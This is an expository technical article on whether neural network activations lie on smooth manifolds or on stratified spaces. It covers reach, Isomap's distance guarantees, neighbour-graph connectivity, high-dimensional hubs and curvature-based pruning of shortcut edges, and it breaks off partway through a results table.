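# The manifold hypothesis and stratified structure in neural network activations

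## What the manifold hypothesis says about activations

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that data with many coordinates, such as photographs or recordings of speech, lie on or near a smooth surface that takes far fewer coordinates to describe. Machine learning researchers first made this claim about raw data. Applied to a neural network, it concerns activations, the lists of numbers the network computes between input and output. A language model may represent one word in its context with 4,096 numbers, which together specify a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. If the hypothesis is right, the points that occur in practice lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions.

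Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network computes from its internal numbers, often takes the manifold hypothesis for granted. Looking up an activation's nearest neighbours, or measuring distance along a path through a cloud of activations, relies on the cloud having roughly the shape of a smooth surface. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) remark that many, if not most, AI papers make this assumption tacitly, and that it guides research as an assumption of bell-shaped data would guide a statistical model. However, people use the term "manifold hypothesis" for several different claims about different sets of points.

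### Activations, layers and token embeddings

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and passes the new list to the next layer. This new list is the layer's activation for that input. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, with one axis for each neuron, so running ten thousand inputs through the network produces a cloud of ten thousand points at every layer. *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), an essay on very small networks, shows how such a cloud changes from layer to layer. In one example, two spirals are slightly entangled in the input, but a straight line can separate them after four hidden layers.

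A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the first layer, it looks up each token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers, in a table. The token "bank" has the same embedding in every sentence. A river bank and a savings bank can end up at different points only in the layers that follow, which mix in the surrounding words.

### Manifolds, reach and geodesic distance

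A manifold of dimension d is a space that looks like flat d-dimensional space near every point, with the same d everywhere. The surface of the Earth is a manifold of dimension 2 because, although it is round as a whole, a flat map works well enough for any one town. Rieck, in *‘What is a Manifold?’, Redux*, illustrates the idea with a bug on a circle, which can only crawl forward or backward wherever it stands, so the circle has dimension 1. Padding the circle's two coordinates with 998 zeros places it in a space of 1,000 dimensions, but the circle still has dimension 1 because one angle is enough to locate any point on it.

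At each point, a smooth manifold has a tangent space, the flat space that lies along it there, like a board on a hillside. Curvature is the rate at which the tangent space tilts as the point moves along the manifold. The tangent space tilts much faster on a small ball than on the Earth, where the change is noticeable only over many miles.

Reach measures how tightly a manifold bends and how close it comes to touching itself. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, define it as the largest distance τ such that every point nearer than τ to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius R has reach R, because its centre is equally close to every point on the circle. Two parallel lines a distance g apart have reach g/2, even though neither line bends, because a point midway between them is equally close to both. The reach can be far smaller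 than the radius of the tightest bend, but never larger. The limits in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) on how much of a manifold fits into a cube rely on this upper bound.

A formula that Fefferman and colleagues take from the mathematician Federer turns the picture into a calculation. Take two points a and b of the set, measure how far b lies from the tangent space at a, double that, and divide by the squared distance between a and b. The largest value over all pairs is one over the reach:

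1/reach = max over a, b of 2 · dist(b, tangent space at a) / |b − a|²

For two points separated by an angle θ on a circle of radius R, the numerator is 2R(1 − cos θ) and the denominator is 2R²(1 − cos θ), so the ratio is exactly 1/R for every pair.

Geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path between two points that stays on the manifold. *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000) illustrates it with a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral. Two points on neighbouring turns are close in a straight line through the gap, but the shortest path along the sheet goes all the way round. If the turns nearly touch, the roll also has a small reach, even where the sheet bends gently.

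### Singular points, strata and local dimension

Many simple shapes are not manifolds. A figure eight looks like a line everywhere except at its crossing, where it looks like a plus sign. Removing the centre of a plus sign leaves four pieces, while removing an interior point from a short piece of line leaves two, and bending or stretching cannot change the number of pieces. The crossing is a singular point, a point near which the space does not look like a smooth manifold. The sharp tip of a cusp is another. A shape with a crossing has zero reach, because arbitrarily close to the crossing there are points with two nearest points on the shape, one on each branch. In the setting of *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026), the reach is zero even though each branch by itself is smooth and has positive reach.

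Rieck gives the example of two spheres glued together at a single point. According to Rieck, manifold learning algorithms tend to treat them either as one large sphere, which greatly overstates their connection, or as two unconnected spheres, which ignores it.

A stratified space is made of manifold pieces, called strata, that may differ in dimension and that fit together along pieces of lower dimension. Removing its singular points leaves ordinary manifolds. For example, suppose a flat, round room opens onto a corridor so thin that one can only walk forward or back in it. The floor has dimension 2, the corridor has dimension 1, and the doorway where they meet is a singular point. *Geometric anomaly detection in data* (Stolz, Tanner and colleagues, 2019) formally defines such a space as built up in steps Y₀ ⊂ Y₁ ⊂ Y₂ ⊂ …, where step i adds only manifolds of dimension i. In the example, Y₀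 holds the doorway and the corridor's far end, Y₁ adds the corridor and the wall of the room, and Y₂ adds the floor. Definitions usually require more than this, in particular that all points of one stratum have surroundings of the same shape. *Sheaf-Theoretic Stratification Learning from Geometric and Topological Perspectives* (Brown and Wang, 2017) gives a more complex example, a doughnut surface pinched to a point at one place with a disc stretched across its hole, and argues that a good deal of interesting data has mixed dimensions and singular points.

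A dataset doesn't mark which points belong to the floor and which to the corridor, but counting neighbours is enough to tell them apart. On an evenly filled manifold of dimension d, the number of points within radius r of a data point grows as r to the power d. The exponent is the local dimension at that point. Doubling the radius therefore multiplies the count by 2 in the corridor, where d is 1, and by 4 in the room, where d is 2. At the doorway, the estimate falls between 1 and 2. If a small ball there holds 50 corridor points and 100 floor points, doubling its radius raises these to 100 and 400. The total grows from 150 to 500, a factor of 3.3, which corresponds to a dimension of about 1.7. At larger radii, floor points make up more of the total and the estimate approaches 2.

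Doubling the radius is impractical in high dimensions. Robinson and colleagues instead plot the logarithm of the number of points within a radius against the logarithm of the radius, and use the slope as the dimension. Around the token "#" in the embedding table of GPT-2, an early language model, the slope is about 53. At that dimension, increasing the radius by only 1% takes in about 70% more points.

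### From face images to hidden layers

Tenenbaum and colleagues made an early case for the hypothesis with 698 computer-rendered images of one face. Each image had 4,096 coordinates, one for each pixel in a 64 by 64 grid, but only two pose angles and the direction of the light varied. Their algorithm, Isomap, joined each image to its six nearest neighbours, estimated geodesic distances from the shortest paths through the resulting graph, and placed the images in a flat space that preserved those distances as closely as possible. The three axes of this space correlated with the two pose angles and the lighting direction at 0.99, 0.90 and 0.92, respectively. Principal component analysis, which can fit only flat surfaces, did not even identify the correct number of dimensions.

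The same paper, one of the founding papers of the field, also contains a case that fits the manifold hypothesis less neatly. The researchers did not expect a set of 1,000 handwritten 2s to have a constant dimension, and Isomap found tendrils sticking out of a thicker mass of points. Along each tendril, an extra stroke or ornament grew more exaggerated.

Whether a given dataset lies near a manifold is an odder question than it sounds, because in one sense the answer is always yes. Any finite set of points lies exactly on some smooth curve that winds from one to the next. The claim gets its content from limits on how large and how twisted the manifold may be, and Fefferman and colleagues built such limits into a formal test, whose final version appeared in 2016. The user fixes a dimension d, a largest volume V, a smallest reach τ and a tolerated error ε. From random samples the algorithm then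 reports one of two findings. Either some d-dimensional manifold within roughly those limits has a mean squared distance of about ε to the data, or no manifold within somewhat stricter limits comes that close. ("Roughly" and "somewhat" stand for a constant factor that depends only on d. There is a zone in between where both findings are true and either answer counts as correct.)

The number of samples the test needs does not depend on how many coordinates the data have, but it does grow with V/τᵈ. For a ten-dimensional manifold, halving the reach multiplies V/τᵈ by 1,024, and the running time grows exponentially in V/τᵈ. Robinson and colleagues add that the paper gives no values for key constants, so nobody can run the test in practice. The test is useful here as an example of what a precise manifold hypothesis has to specify.

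*Representation Learning* (2012), a review of methods by which networks learn features, tied the hypothesis to neural networks. In its account, a learned representation can serve as coordinates on the data manifold, with values that change when the input moves along the manifold and hardly change when it moves off it. A footnote adds that there may be several disconnected manifolds of different dimensions. The later *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* describes classification as pulling tangled manifolds apart. It also proves that a layer with as many outputs as inputs, an invertible weight matrix and the smooth activation function tanh stretches and squashes space but never cuts or folds it, so a manifold passed through the layer remains a manifold of the same dimension.

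The proof does not cover layers that use the ReLU, a common nonlinear function that replaces each negative number with zero. For example, if the data fill a disc centred to the left of the vertical axis, with a cap extending to the right of it, applying the ReLU to the horizontal coordinate leaves the cap unchanged and flattens the rest onto the axis. The flattened part is a line segment longer than the cap is tall, so it extends past the cap at both ends. The result is a two-dimensional region with two one-dimensional segments attached, so the activations need not lie on a smooth manifold even if the data do.

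### Four claims with one name

People who invoke the manifold hypothesis may mean any of at least four things. From weakest to strongest, the claim is that the points lie near:

1. some set of low dimension, which may branch, cross itself or be rough at every scale;
2. a stratified space, whose manifold pieces may meet and may differ in dimension;
3. a union of manifolds, whose pieces may still differ in dimension but stay apart, so that there are no singular points;
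4. one connected smooth manifold with a large reach.

Each claim implies the ones above it in the list. Evidence that the dimension is low does not support a method that relies on the last claim.

The textbook definition of a manifold falls between the last two. It concerns only what a space looks like near each point, so two separate spheres together form a two-dimensional manifold. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) found separate pieces of varying dimension in collections of images. They note in a footnote that their hypothesis differs from the standard one because the dimension varies, and that disconnection alone would not make it different. The test of Fefferman and colleagues likewise does not require the manifold to be connected.

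Gaps and singular points are different problems. If two spheres are separate, no path within the shape connects them, so the geodesic distance between them has no finite value, but every point still has a neighbourhood that looks like a plane. If the spheres touch at a point, a path connects every pair of points, but the shape no longer looks like a plane around the point of contact, and its reach is zero.

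Some recent work adopts a weaker, local version of the hypothesis. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites the doubts about a single global manifold and assumes only that some smooth manifold approximates the data within each sufficiently small neighbourhood of related meanings. The paper treats this "local manifold" view and the stratified view as more or less the same, but they differ at a junction between strata, where no neighbourhood, however small, looks like a single manifold.

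Stating the hypothesis also requires choosing how close the points must lie to the surface. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), which builds a theory of language model activations on a smooth manifold, acknowledges that a "thick" set describes activations better if they stray far from the surface. It also acknowledges that smoothness may fail where a model's behaviour changes abruptly, but treats such places as a set of measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen point almost never lands on one. This is a reasonable defence for averages over many points but a weak one for paths, because two regions can meet at a single point that every path between them must cross.

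### Concepts as directions

Much interpretability work starts from another geometric assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents a concept, such as a text being in French, as a direction in activation space. The distance of an activation along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to an activation should push the network's output towards the concept. An activation is a weighted sum of many such directions.

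The two hypotheses can be compatible. Suppose a network has thousands of directions but uses only two for any one input. Activations for inputs that use the same two directions fill a plane, those for another pair fill another plane, and planes that share a direction cross along a line. The result is a stratified space with flat strata. *Representation Learning* describes a similar structure in sparse coding, which rebuilds each input from a few entries in a dictionary of directions and uses a different subset of the dictionary to model the tangent space at each point. A concept whose values form a loop, like the days of the week, is harder to describe with directions, because moving steadily along a single direction never leads back to the start. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) cites work by Shafran and colleagues that favours structured regions over isolated directions as the units of description.

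### Three different sets of points

Researchers have applied these claims to three kinds of object inside a language model. The table of token embeddings is a finite set of points, one per token, that stays fixed after training. The activations at one layer over a body of text form a much larger cloud of points, whose shape depends on both the network and the text. Source code and poetry, for example, may occupy different regions. The activations for one concept are a small selection from that cloud, such as one average point for each day of the week. The curve or surface they trace as the concept's value changes is called a concept manifold.

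Evidence about a model's input data, its embedding table or its later activations does not settle the question for the other two. Robinson and colleagues reject the manifold hypothesis for the embedding tables of four language models, but the layers after the table compute new points, and a layer can crease a smooth shape or untangle a tangled one. Robinson and colleagues need a separate theorem, with its own conditions, to argue that singular points in the table carry through to the model's output. Brown and colleagues' finding about images concerns pixels, not activations.

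A simple curve for a single concept also doesn't determine the shape of the layer's activations as a whole. A circle on one of Rieck's two glued spheres, away from where they are joined, is a manifold, but the space that contains it is not. Conversely, a figure eight is not a manifold because it crosses itself, but it can be drawn on a flat sheet of paper, which is a manifold.

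## Mathematical conditions for trusting neighbour graphs and geodesic distances

Researchers have only a finite sample of points on or near the manifold, so they cannot directly measure the geodesic distance between two activations. They usually estimate it using a neighbour graph, which joins each point to the points close to it. The estimate is the length of the shortest path through the graph, called the graph distance. Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which this estimate is reliable, and these are much stricter than requiring the data to lie near some manifold.

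### The Isomap procedure

Isomap, the algorithm that mapped the face images, is the standard version of this idea. The user first chooses either a radius r or a number k. The radius rule joins any two points whose straight-line distance is at most r, and the k rule joins each point to its k nearest neighbours. Under the k rule, A can be one of B's k nearest neighbours without B being one of A's. Maier, Hein and von Luxburg (2009), in *Optimal construction of k-nearest neighbor graphs for identifying noisy clusters*, call a graph symmetric if an edge requires only one of the two points to be a near neighbour of the other, and mutual if it requires both. Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2024) point out in *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* that theorists tend to analyse the radius rule because it is simpler, while practitioners mostly use the k rule.

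Each edge then gets a weight equal to the straight-line distance between its ends. *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs* studies how the choice of weights affects what the graph distance converges to. If distance under the k rule were measured by counting edges, a route through a sparse region would look shorter than it is, because edges are longer there and the route uses fewer of them.

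To find the shortest routes, the algorithm starts with a table that gives, for every pair of points, the length of the edge joining them, or infinity if no edge does. It goes through the points one at a time and, for every pair, replaces the current entry if a route through that point is shorter. At the end, the table holds the graph distances, and any pair still at infinity has no route between them.

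In an idealized case, the average activations for the seven days of the week lie in order, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are then three steps apart, or 2.69 along the circle. If the graph connects each day to its k = 2 nearest neighbours, the days before and after it, the shortest route from Monday to Thursday has three edges and a length of 2.60, about 3% too short. With k = 4, the route can skip a day, and its length drops to 2.43. With k = 6, every pair of days has its own edge, so the geodesic estimate is the straight-line distance, 1.95.

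Isomap's last step, multidimensional scaling, turns the graph distances into a flat map. Trosset and Büyükbaş (2020), in *Rehabilitating Isomap*, argue that critics have blamed Isomap for distortions caused by the manifold itself. In a well-known example, a Swiss roll has a rectangular strip missing from its middle, and Isomap's map enlarges the hole. The graph distances are right, because paths along the manifold must go round the hole, but no flat map can reproduce them all. A method that uses graph distances without drawing a map does not have this problem.

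### The guarantee and its conditions

Two numbers describe how a manifold sits in the surrounding space. The minimum radius of curvature, r₀, is the radius of the tightest bend in any geodesic. The minimum branch separation, s₀, measures how close the manifold comes to itself at points that are far apart along it. It is the largest number such that any two points less than s₀ apart in a straight line are within πr₀ of each other along the manifold. A Swiss roll with gentle bends and nearly touching turns has a large r₀ and a small s₀. A manifold's reach combines both effects in one number.

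In 2000 Bernstein and colleagues proved the result on which Isomap rests, and Trosset and Büyükbaş give a cleaned-up version. Choose a tolerated error λ between 0 and 1. Let r be the connection radius, and let δ be a distance such that every point of the manifold, sampled or not, has a sample point closer than δ along the manifold. Then for every pair of sample points

(1 − λ) · geodesic distance ≤ graph distance ≤ (1 + λ) · geodesic distance

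provided that the graph is connected and

- r < s₀, so that no edge jumps between separate branches;
- r ≤ (2/π) · r₀ · √(24λ), so that edges are short compared with the bends;
- δ ≤ λr/4, so that the sample is dense compared with the edges.

In the proof, the upper limit comes from cutting the true geodesic into pieces a little shorter than r and replacing each cut point with the nearest sample point. Consecutive sample points are then close enough to share an edge, and the route grows by at most 2δ per piece. The lower limit comes from bounding how much length an edge can save by cutting across a bend. The saving is greatest on a circle of radius r₀, where a chord is shorter than its arc of length ℓ by a fraction of at most ℓ²/(24r₀²), which is the source of the 24.

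Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 with an opening 0.2 wide, like a letter C, so r₀ is 1 and s₀ is 0.2. For 10% accuracy, the curvature alone would allow edges up to 0.99 long, but the opening limits them to less than 0.2. Every point on the curve must then be within 0.005 of a sample point, which takes about 600 evenly spaced points, or roughly 5,000 random ones because random samples leave gaps. The guarantee requires more points than this example needs. With only 62 evenly spaced points and edges joining those within 0.19 of each other, the graph distance from one end of the C to the other is within 0.05% of the true value.

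In higher dimensions the sampling condition requires a very large number of points, because balls of radius δ around the sample points have to cover the manifold. Covering a piece of volume 1, with r₀ equal to 1, no near-contacts and the same 10% error, takes at least 520 points in two dimensions and nearly 5 × 10¹⁵ in ten. Dyballa and Zucker (2023) observe that researchers rarely have enough data to satisfy such bounds and do not know the right k in advance. They add that researchers who assume a manifold seldom try to assess its dimension, curvature or reach, although all of these could affect the choice of k.

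Trosset and Büyükbaş show that the proof works without assuming the manifold is convex. *Unconstrained and Curvature-Constrained Shortest-Path Distances and their Approximation* (Arias-Castro and Le Gouic, 2017) bounds the two kinds of error separately. Sparse sampling can make the graph distance too long by a fraction of at most 4δ/r, where δ is now a straight-line distance. Cutting across bends can make it too short by a fraction of roughly 0.2(r/r₀)². A smaller radius reduces the second error but increases the first, so r has to shrink as the data grow, but more slowly than the gaps between sample points.

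### How large k must be to connect the graph

If a neighbour graph is disconnected, the graph distance between points in different components is infinite, even when the manifold is connected. For points placed at random in a square, the number of neighbours k needed to keep the graph connected grows with the logarithm of the number of points n. Walters (2011), in *Small components in k-nearest neighbour graphs*, puts the threshold between 0.3043 log n and 0.4125 log n. For large n, the graph is almost certainly disconnected if k is below this range and almost certainly connected if k is above it. The range is 2.8 to 3.8 for 10,000 points and 4.2 to 5.7 for a million, but these figures are only indicative because the result holds in the limit of large n.

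*Randomized Near Neighbor Graphs, Giant Components, and Applications in Data Science* (2017) notes that if k stays fixed while the sample size n grows, the graph is disconnected with very high likelihood. Walters describes how this can happen. Suppose k + 1 points fall inside a small disc, with no other points within three times its radius. Each of them then has all of its k nearest neighbours inside the disc. This is unlikely at any one spot, but a larger sample has more spots where it can happen. A point outside may still have one of these points among its own k nearest neighbours, which connects the clump to the rest of the graph. When k is just above the connectivity threshold, the symmetric graph is connected but still contains such clumps, so a search that only follows each point's own nearest neighbours can get stuck in one.

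Such accidents normally affect only a few points. In Walters's setting, for any k proportional to log n, nearly all the points belong to one giant component and the rest form small clumps. *On the metric distortion of nearest-neighbour graphs on random point sets* (2008) reports a result by Häggström and Meester that k = 2 is enough to produce an infinite connected cluster in an unbounded space of high enough dimension. If a graph with k well above log n still splits into two large parts, bad luck in sampling is unlikely to be the cause, and a real gap or a region with very sparse data is more plausible.

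For the radius rule, Penrose and Yang (2024), in *Fluctuations of the connectivity threshold and largest nearest-neighbour link*, give the corresponding formula. In a region of volume V and dimension d ≥ 2, the connecting radius satisfies, to leading order,

r^d ≈ (2 − 2/d) · V · log n / (n · θ),

where θ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. With high probability this is also the radius at which the last isolated point acquires a neighbour. For 10,000 points in a square of side 1, it comes to 0.017. For 10,000 points in a ten-dimensional ball of volume 1, it comes to about 0.48, when the ball's own radius is only 0.91. A graph that is just connected in ten dimensions therefore has edges more than half as long as the radius of the whole dataset, which conflicts with the requirement that edges be short.

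### Gaps between separate pieces

Suppose 50 activations form a cluster one unit across, and 9,950 others form a second cluster of the same width, ten units away. If k is 49 or less, every point's k nearest neighbours lie in its own cluster, so the graph has no edge across the gap and the graph distance between the clusters is infinite. If k is 50, each point in the small cluster has only 49 others near it, so its fiftieth neighbour must be in the large cluster. Every distance between the clusters is then finite, but it consists of ten units of empty space plus a unit or two inside the clusters.

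No value of k gives the correct distance between the two clusters, because no path on the data joins them. An infinite distance is less misleading than a finite one, but it is easy to miss because Isomap keeps only the largest connected component of a disconnected graph. It drops the other points from its map, here all 50 members of the small cluster.

A tenfold larger sample would put 500 points in the small cluster, and k = 50 would no longer force an edge between the clusters. More data would remove this false edge but would not create a path where none exists. An embedding table has only one point per token, so it cannot be enlarged this way. The mutual rule helps in both cases. Each point in the large cluster has 50 closer neighbours in its own cluster, so no point in the small cluster is among its 50 nearest, and the two clusters stay unconnected.

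For data in clusters separated by empty space, Maier and colleagues prove that any k between a multiple of log n and a multiple of n recovers the clusters with high probability, once n is large enough. To their surprise, the best k is proportional to n. A graph built with that k is poorly suited to measuring distances inside the clusters, because each neighbourhood covers a fixed share of its cluster however much data there is, so the edges never become short compared with the cluster's bends.

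Noise also makes separate components harder to distinguish by leaving stray points in the gap between them. Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025) assume in their *EmbedOR* proofs that separate components lie farther apart than the connection radius, and they model noise as random extra edges. They say that edges between different components occur in almost all real data.

### Folds and shortcut edges

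If the radius exceeds the branch separation on the C-shaped curve, an edge joins the two ends across the opening and reduces the distance between them from 6.08 to 0.2. This one edge also creates a shorter route between any two points more than about half the curve apart, so the distances for about 23% of all pairs are wrong.

Under the k rule, a small sample can by itself create a shortcut across the opening. With 62 evenly spaced points, each end's third-nearest neighbour on its own side is 0.3 away, but the opposite end is only 0.2 away, so k = 3 connects the two ends. With 610 points, the third neighbour is 0.03 away, and k = 3 no longer connects them. More data therefore prevents shortcuts across folds, as long as k grows much more slowly than n and the points lie on the curve itself.

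If the sample points lie only near the manifold, the margin for choosing the neighbourhood radius shrinks. Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, added a little random noise to each point of the 1,000-point Swiss roll from the original Isomap paper. A radius of 5 had worked on the clean data, but with the same radius on the noisy data, Isomap folded the sheet over itself. They concluded that the method is unstable, and that choosing the radius "just right" requires knowledge of the manifold that the method should provide.

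Isomap's inventors replied alongside the comment that a radius between 4.3 and 4.6 handles the same amount of noise. They proposed choosing the radius by checking two quantities. The share of points outside the largest component rises if the radius is too small, and the share of variation in the graph distances that a flat map fails to reproduce rises if it is too large. On the clean roll, any radius from 3.5 to 6.2 kept both low. On the noisy roll, the range narrowed to between 3.5 and 4.6, and at 5 the flat map failed to reproduce a quarter of the variation. With 1,000 points, the method tolerated noise with a standard deviation of up to about 12% of the separation between branches, and with 2,000 points up to 20%.

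The reply shows that a good radius often exists and can be found from the data, but the test works so well on the Swiss roll because the roll is a flat sheet. A sphere has no flat map that preserves its distances, so the unexplained share stays well above zero even when the graph has no shortcuts, and is of little use for choosing the radius. The same problem may arise with activations whose true shape is unknown.

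The reply also gives a correction for noise. If every point lies within c of the manifold, the largest safe radius drops by 2c. On the C, noise of up to 0.05 reduces it from 0.2 to 0.1, and noise of 0.1 leaves no safe radius. In their paper on pruning shortcut edges, Saidi and colleagues derive similar corrections for a manifold without a boundary, in which the minimum radius of curvature also shrinks by the noise level. Collecting more equally noisy points does not help once noise fills the opening of the C.

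### Pieces of different dimension

The guarantee assumes a single manifold with the same dimension throughout. In a stratified space or a union of manifolds, the same k corresponds to very different distances on different pieces. If n = 10,000 points are spread evenly over a unit cube in d dimensions and k = 10, a point's ten nearest neighbours take up about a thousandth of the volume, so the neighbourhood radius is roughly (k/n)^(1/d), ignoring a factor for the shape of a ball.

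| Dimension of the piece | Radius that holds 10 neighbours | Neighbours within a radius of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | about 300 |
| 2 | 0.03 | about 9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | almost always none |

With the same k, neighbours on the curve are almost the same point, while neighbours in the ten-dimensional piece may be halfway across it. The Isomap paper warns that k, although easier to set than a radius, may mislead when the local dimension varies, and for this reason it uses a radius for the handwritten 2s. But a single radius also fails here, because the value that suits the two-dimensional piece leaves the ten-dimensional piece without edges, as the table's last column shows.

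A dense piece of low dimension can also fill the neighbour lists of a sparse one without touching it. For example, a straight line of length 1 with 10,000 points on it might lie beside the ten-dimensional piece, with one point of that piece 0.3 away from the middle of the line. That point's nearest neighbours in its own piece are around 0.5 away, but about 8,000 points of the line are closer, so all ten of its listed neighbours lie on the line. An average over those neighbours, or a label copied from them, describes the wrong piece. The mutual rule removes these edges, because points on the line have only each other as listed neighbours, but it may leave the point with no edges.

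More data shrinks every radius in the table, but at very unequal rates. With a million points per piece, the radius for ten neighbours falls to 0.00001 on the curve and 0.3 in ten dimensions, so the ratio between them rises from about 500 to about 30,000. For the point beside the line, neighbours from its own piece are as close as the line only once that piece has about 1.7 million points. More data can therefore correct the mistaken neighbour lists in principle, but it makes the mismatch of scales worse.

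### Junctions between strata

If a line passes through a plane at a right angle, the junction is a singular point, so the theorem of Bernstein and colleagues does not apply, but shortest paths still exist. The shortest path from a point on the line to a point on the plane follows the line to the junction and then runs straight across the plane.

Arias-Castro and Le Gouic prove that graph distances can still converge to the lengths of such paths even when the set is not a manifold. The set must be closed and bounded, and points that are close in space must also be close along the set. For example, a bounded piece of a plane crossed by a line segment meets these conditions. For convergence, the graph's connection radius must shrink to zero, and the gaps in the sample must shrink faster than the radius.

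The corner slows convergence. An edge of length r across a right angle replaces up to 1.41r of path, so it shortens the distance by up to 0.41r. On an L with arms of length 1 and a connection radius of 0.1, the graph distance from end to end is about 1.96 instead of 2, an error of 2%. On a smooth circle of radius 1, edges of the same length give an error of only 0.04%. The sharper bounds of Arias-Castro and Le Gouic require shortest paths with bounded curvature, so they do not cover paths around a corner, where the curvature is unbounded.

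Distance estimates therefore remain valid across a junction, but methods that rely on a tangent space fail there. One such method, local PCA, estimates the tangent space at a point from the directions in which its neighbours vary most. Suppose a ball around the junction of a line and a plane holds 50 points from the line and 100 from the plane. The plane's two directions each account for 37.5% of the variation and the line's direction for 25%, so local PCA finds three dimensions, although the line has one and the plane has two. At a tenth of the radius, points from the line outnumber those from the plane five to one, and the line's direction accounts for 77% of the variation. The estimate depends on the radius, and no radius gives the correct tangent space because none exists at the junction.

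A method that moves an activation along an estimated tangent direction has the same problem. If the line ends at the plane instead of passing through it, a step that continues along the line past the plane lands where there are no data. Staying on the data would require a right-angle turn into the plane, and the direction of the line doesn't determine which way to turn.

One might try to restore smoothness by allowing only paths that bend gently. Arias-Castro and Le Gouic study these curvature-limited distances, which other researchers have used to separate surfaces that cross. On a figure eight, the limit stops a path from switching branches at the crossing, which helps tell the branches apart. But joining a permitted path into the crossing to a permitted path out of it can produce a path that bends too sharply, so the distance between two points can exceed the sum of their distances to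 the crossing. On the L, the two ends are infinitely far apart because no permitted path can turn the corner.

With more data the neighbourhoods shrink, and a smaller share of points has neighbours from both strata. This is enough for statistics that average over the whole cloud, but it doesn't help at the junction or on a path that has to go through it.

### Near-equal distances and hubs in high dimensions

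All of these methods assume that a point's nearest neighbours are distinctly nearer than the rest. In high dimensions this stops being true, an effect known as distance concentration. For two random points in a d-dimensional cube of side 1, the average distance is about √(d/6), while the standard deviation stays near 0.24 as d grows. With 1,000 dimensions, the average is 12.9 and nearly all pairs are within 0.7 of it.

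The relevant dimension is the intrinsic one, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data, because padding a circle's coordinates with zeros changes none of its distances. Where the local dimension is d, the tenth neighbour is about 10^(1/d) times as far away as the first. This factor is 10 on a curve, 3.2 on a surface and 1.26 in ten dimensions. Robinson and colleagues found a local dimension of 53 around the token "#" in GPT-2's embedding table, which gives a factor of 1.04, so small errors in the distances can completely reorder the neighbours. Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour at that dimension would require 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵, times as many points.

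Noise can bring the problem back even for a simple shape, because small errors in every coordinate add up. If points on a circle of radius 1 in 4,096 dimensions have noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 added to each coordinate, two points at the same angle end up about 0.9 apart. No edge in the graph is much shorter than that. The order of the neighbours is still roughly right for points that are well separated along the circle, but a route made of many steps between nearby points gains about 0.9 in length with each step. Adding more points doesn't shorten the edges, but reducing the noise does, for instance by first projecting the data onto the few directions in which they vary most.

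High dimensions also produce hubs, points that appear on far more neighbour lists than others. Each point lists k others, so a point appears on k lists on average, but the distribution can be very uneven. Suppose 10,000 points are drawn from a Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Most of them lie about 31.6 from the centre. A point 30.2 from the centre is slightly closer to nearly all the others, and because the distances are so similar, this is enough to put it on many lists. With k = 10, it appears on roughly several dozen lists, while a point at the typical distance appears on about one.

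In a symmetric graph, a hub connects any two points that have it among their k nearest neighbours by a path of two edges, however far apart they are along the data. The graph therefore gives similarly short estimates for many different geodesic distances. The mutual rule prevents hubs from connecting so many points by limiting every point to k edges, but a point that is not among any other point's k nearest neighbours then has no edges and is cut off from the rest of the graph.

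## Experiments on synthetic shapes with known junctions and gaps

The guarantees for neighbour graphs depend on quantities such as branch separation, which nobody can determine from a sample of activations. With synthetic data, the researcher chooses the shape, draws random points from it and adds a set amount of noise. The researcher then knows which edges of the neighbour graph are shortcuts and which points are singular, and can count a method's mistakes. Researchers have used such tests mainly on methods that delete shortcut edges or locate singular points.

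### Pruning shortcut edges by curvature

The simplest repair is to delete the longest edges, but shortcut edges are not always longer than good ones. ORC-ManL, the pruning algorithm of Saidi and colleagues, relies instead on how much the surroundings of an edge's two ends overlap. It measures this with the Ollivier-Ricci curvature of the edge. For an edge between x and y, spread one unit of sand evenly over x's neighbours, leaving out y. Then find the cheapest way to move the sand so that it lies evenly over y's neighbours, leaving out x. If W is the average number of edges that a grain crosses, the curvature is

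κ = 1 − W

When x and y have the same neighbours, no sand moves and κ is 1. A neighbour of x is never more than three edges from a neighbour of y, because a route through x and y always exists, so κ cannot fall below −2. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute κ for every edge, counting each edge as one step whatever its length.
2. Put every edge with κ ≤ −1 + 4(1 − δ) into a candidate set. With the standard setting δ = 0.8, the cut-off is −0.2.
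3. Take all the candidates out of the graph, and measure the shortest remaining route between the two ends of each one, now using real lengths.
4. Delete a candidate for good if this detour is longer than π(π + 1)(1 − λ) / (2√(24λ)) connection radii, and put it back otherwise. With the standard λ = 0.01, the limit is about 13 radii.

On the C-shaped curve with an opening 0.2 wide, a connection radius of 0.25 creates shortcuts across the opening. The edge between the two ends has a curvature of about −1, because most neighbours of one end are three edges from most neighbours of the other. Without the shortcuts, the route between the ends is 6.08 long, which exceeds the limit of 3.3, so the algorithm deletes the edge between them.

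Step 4 is there because good edges can also have very negative curvature. Saidi and colleagues measured how much the step matters on ten noisy shapes, five made of curves in the plane and five of surfaces in three dimensions. The table gives the results for five of the ten shapes. Each cell shows the share of good edges removed, then the share of shortcuts removed.

| Shape | ORC-ManL | Curvature alone | Edge length alone |
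|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles | 0% / 100% | 12.6% / 100% | 0.8% / 80.3% |
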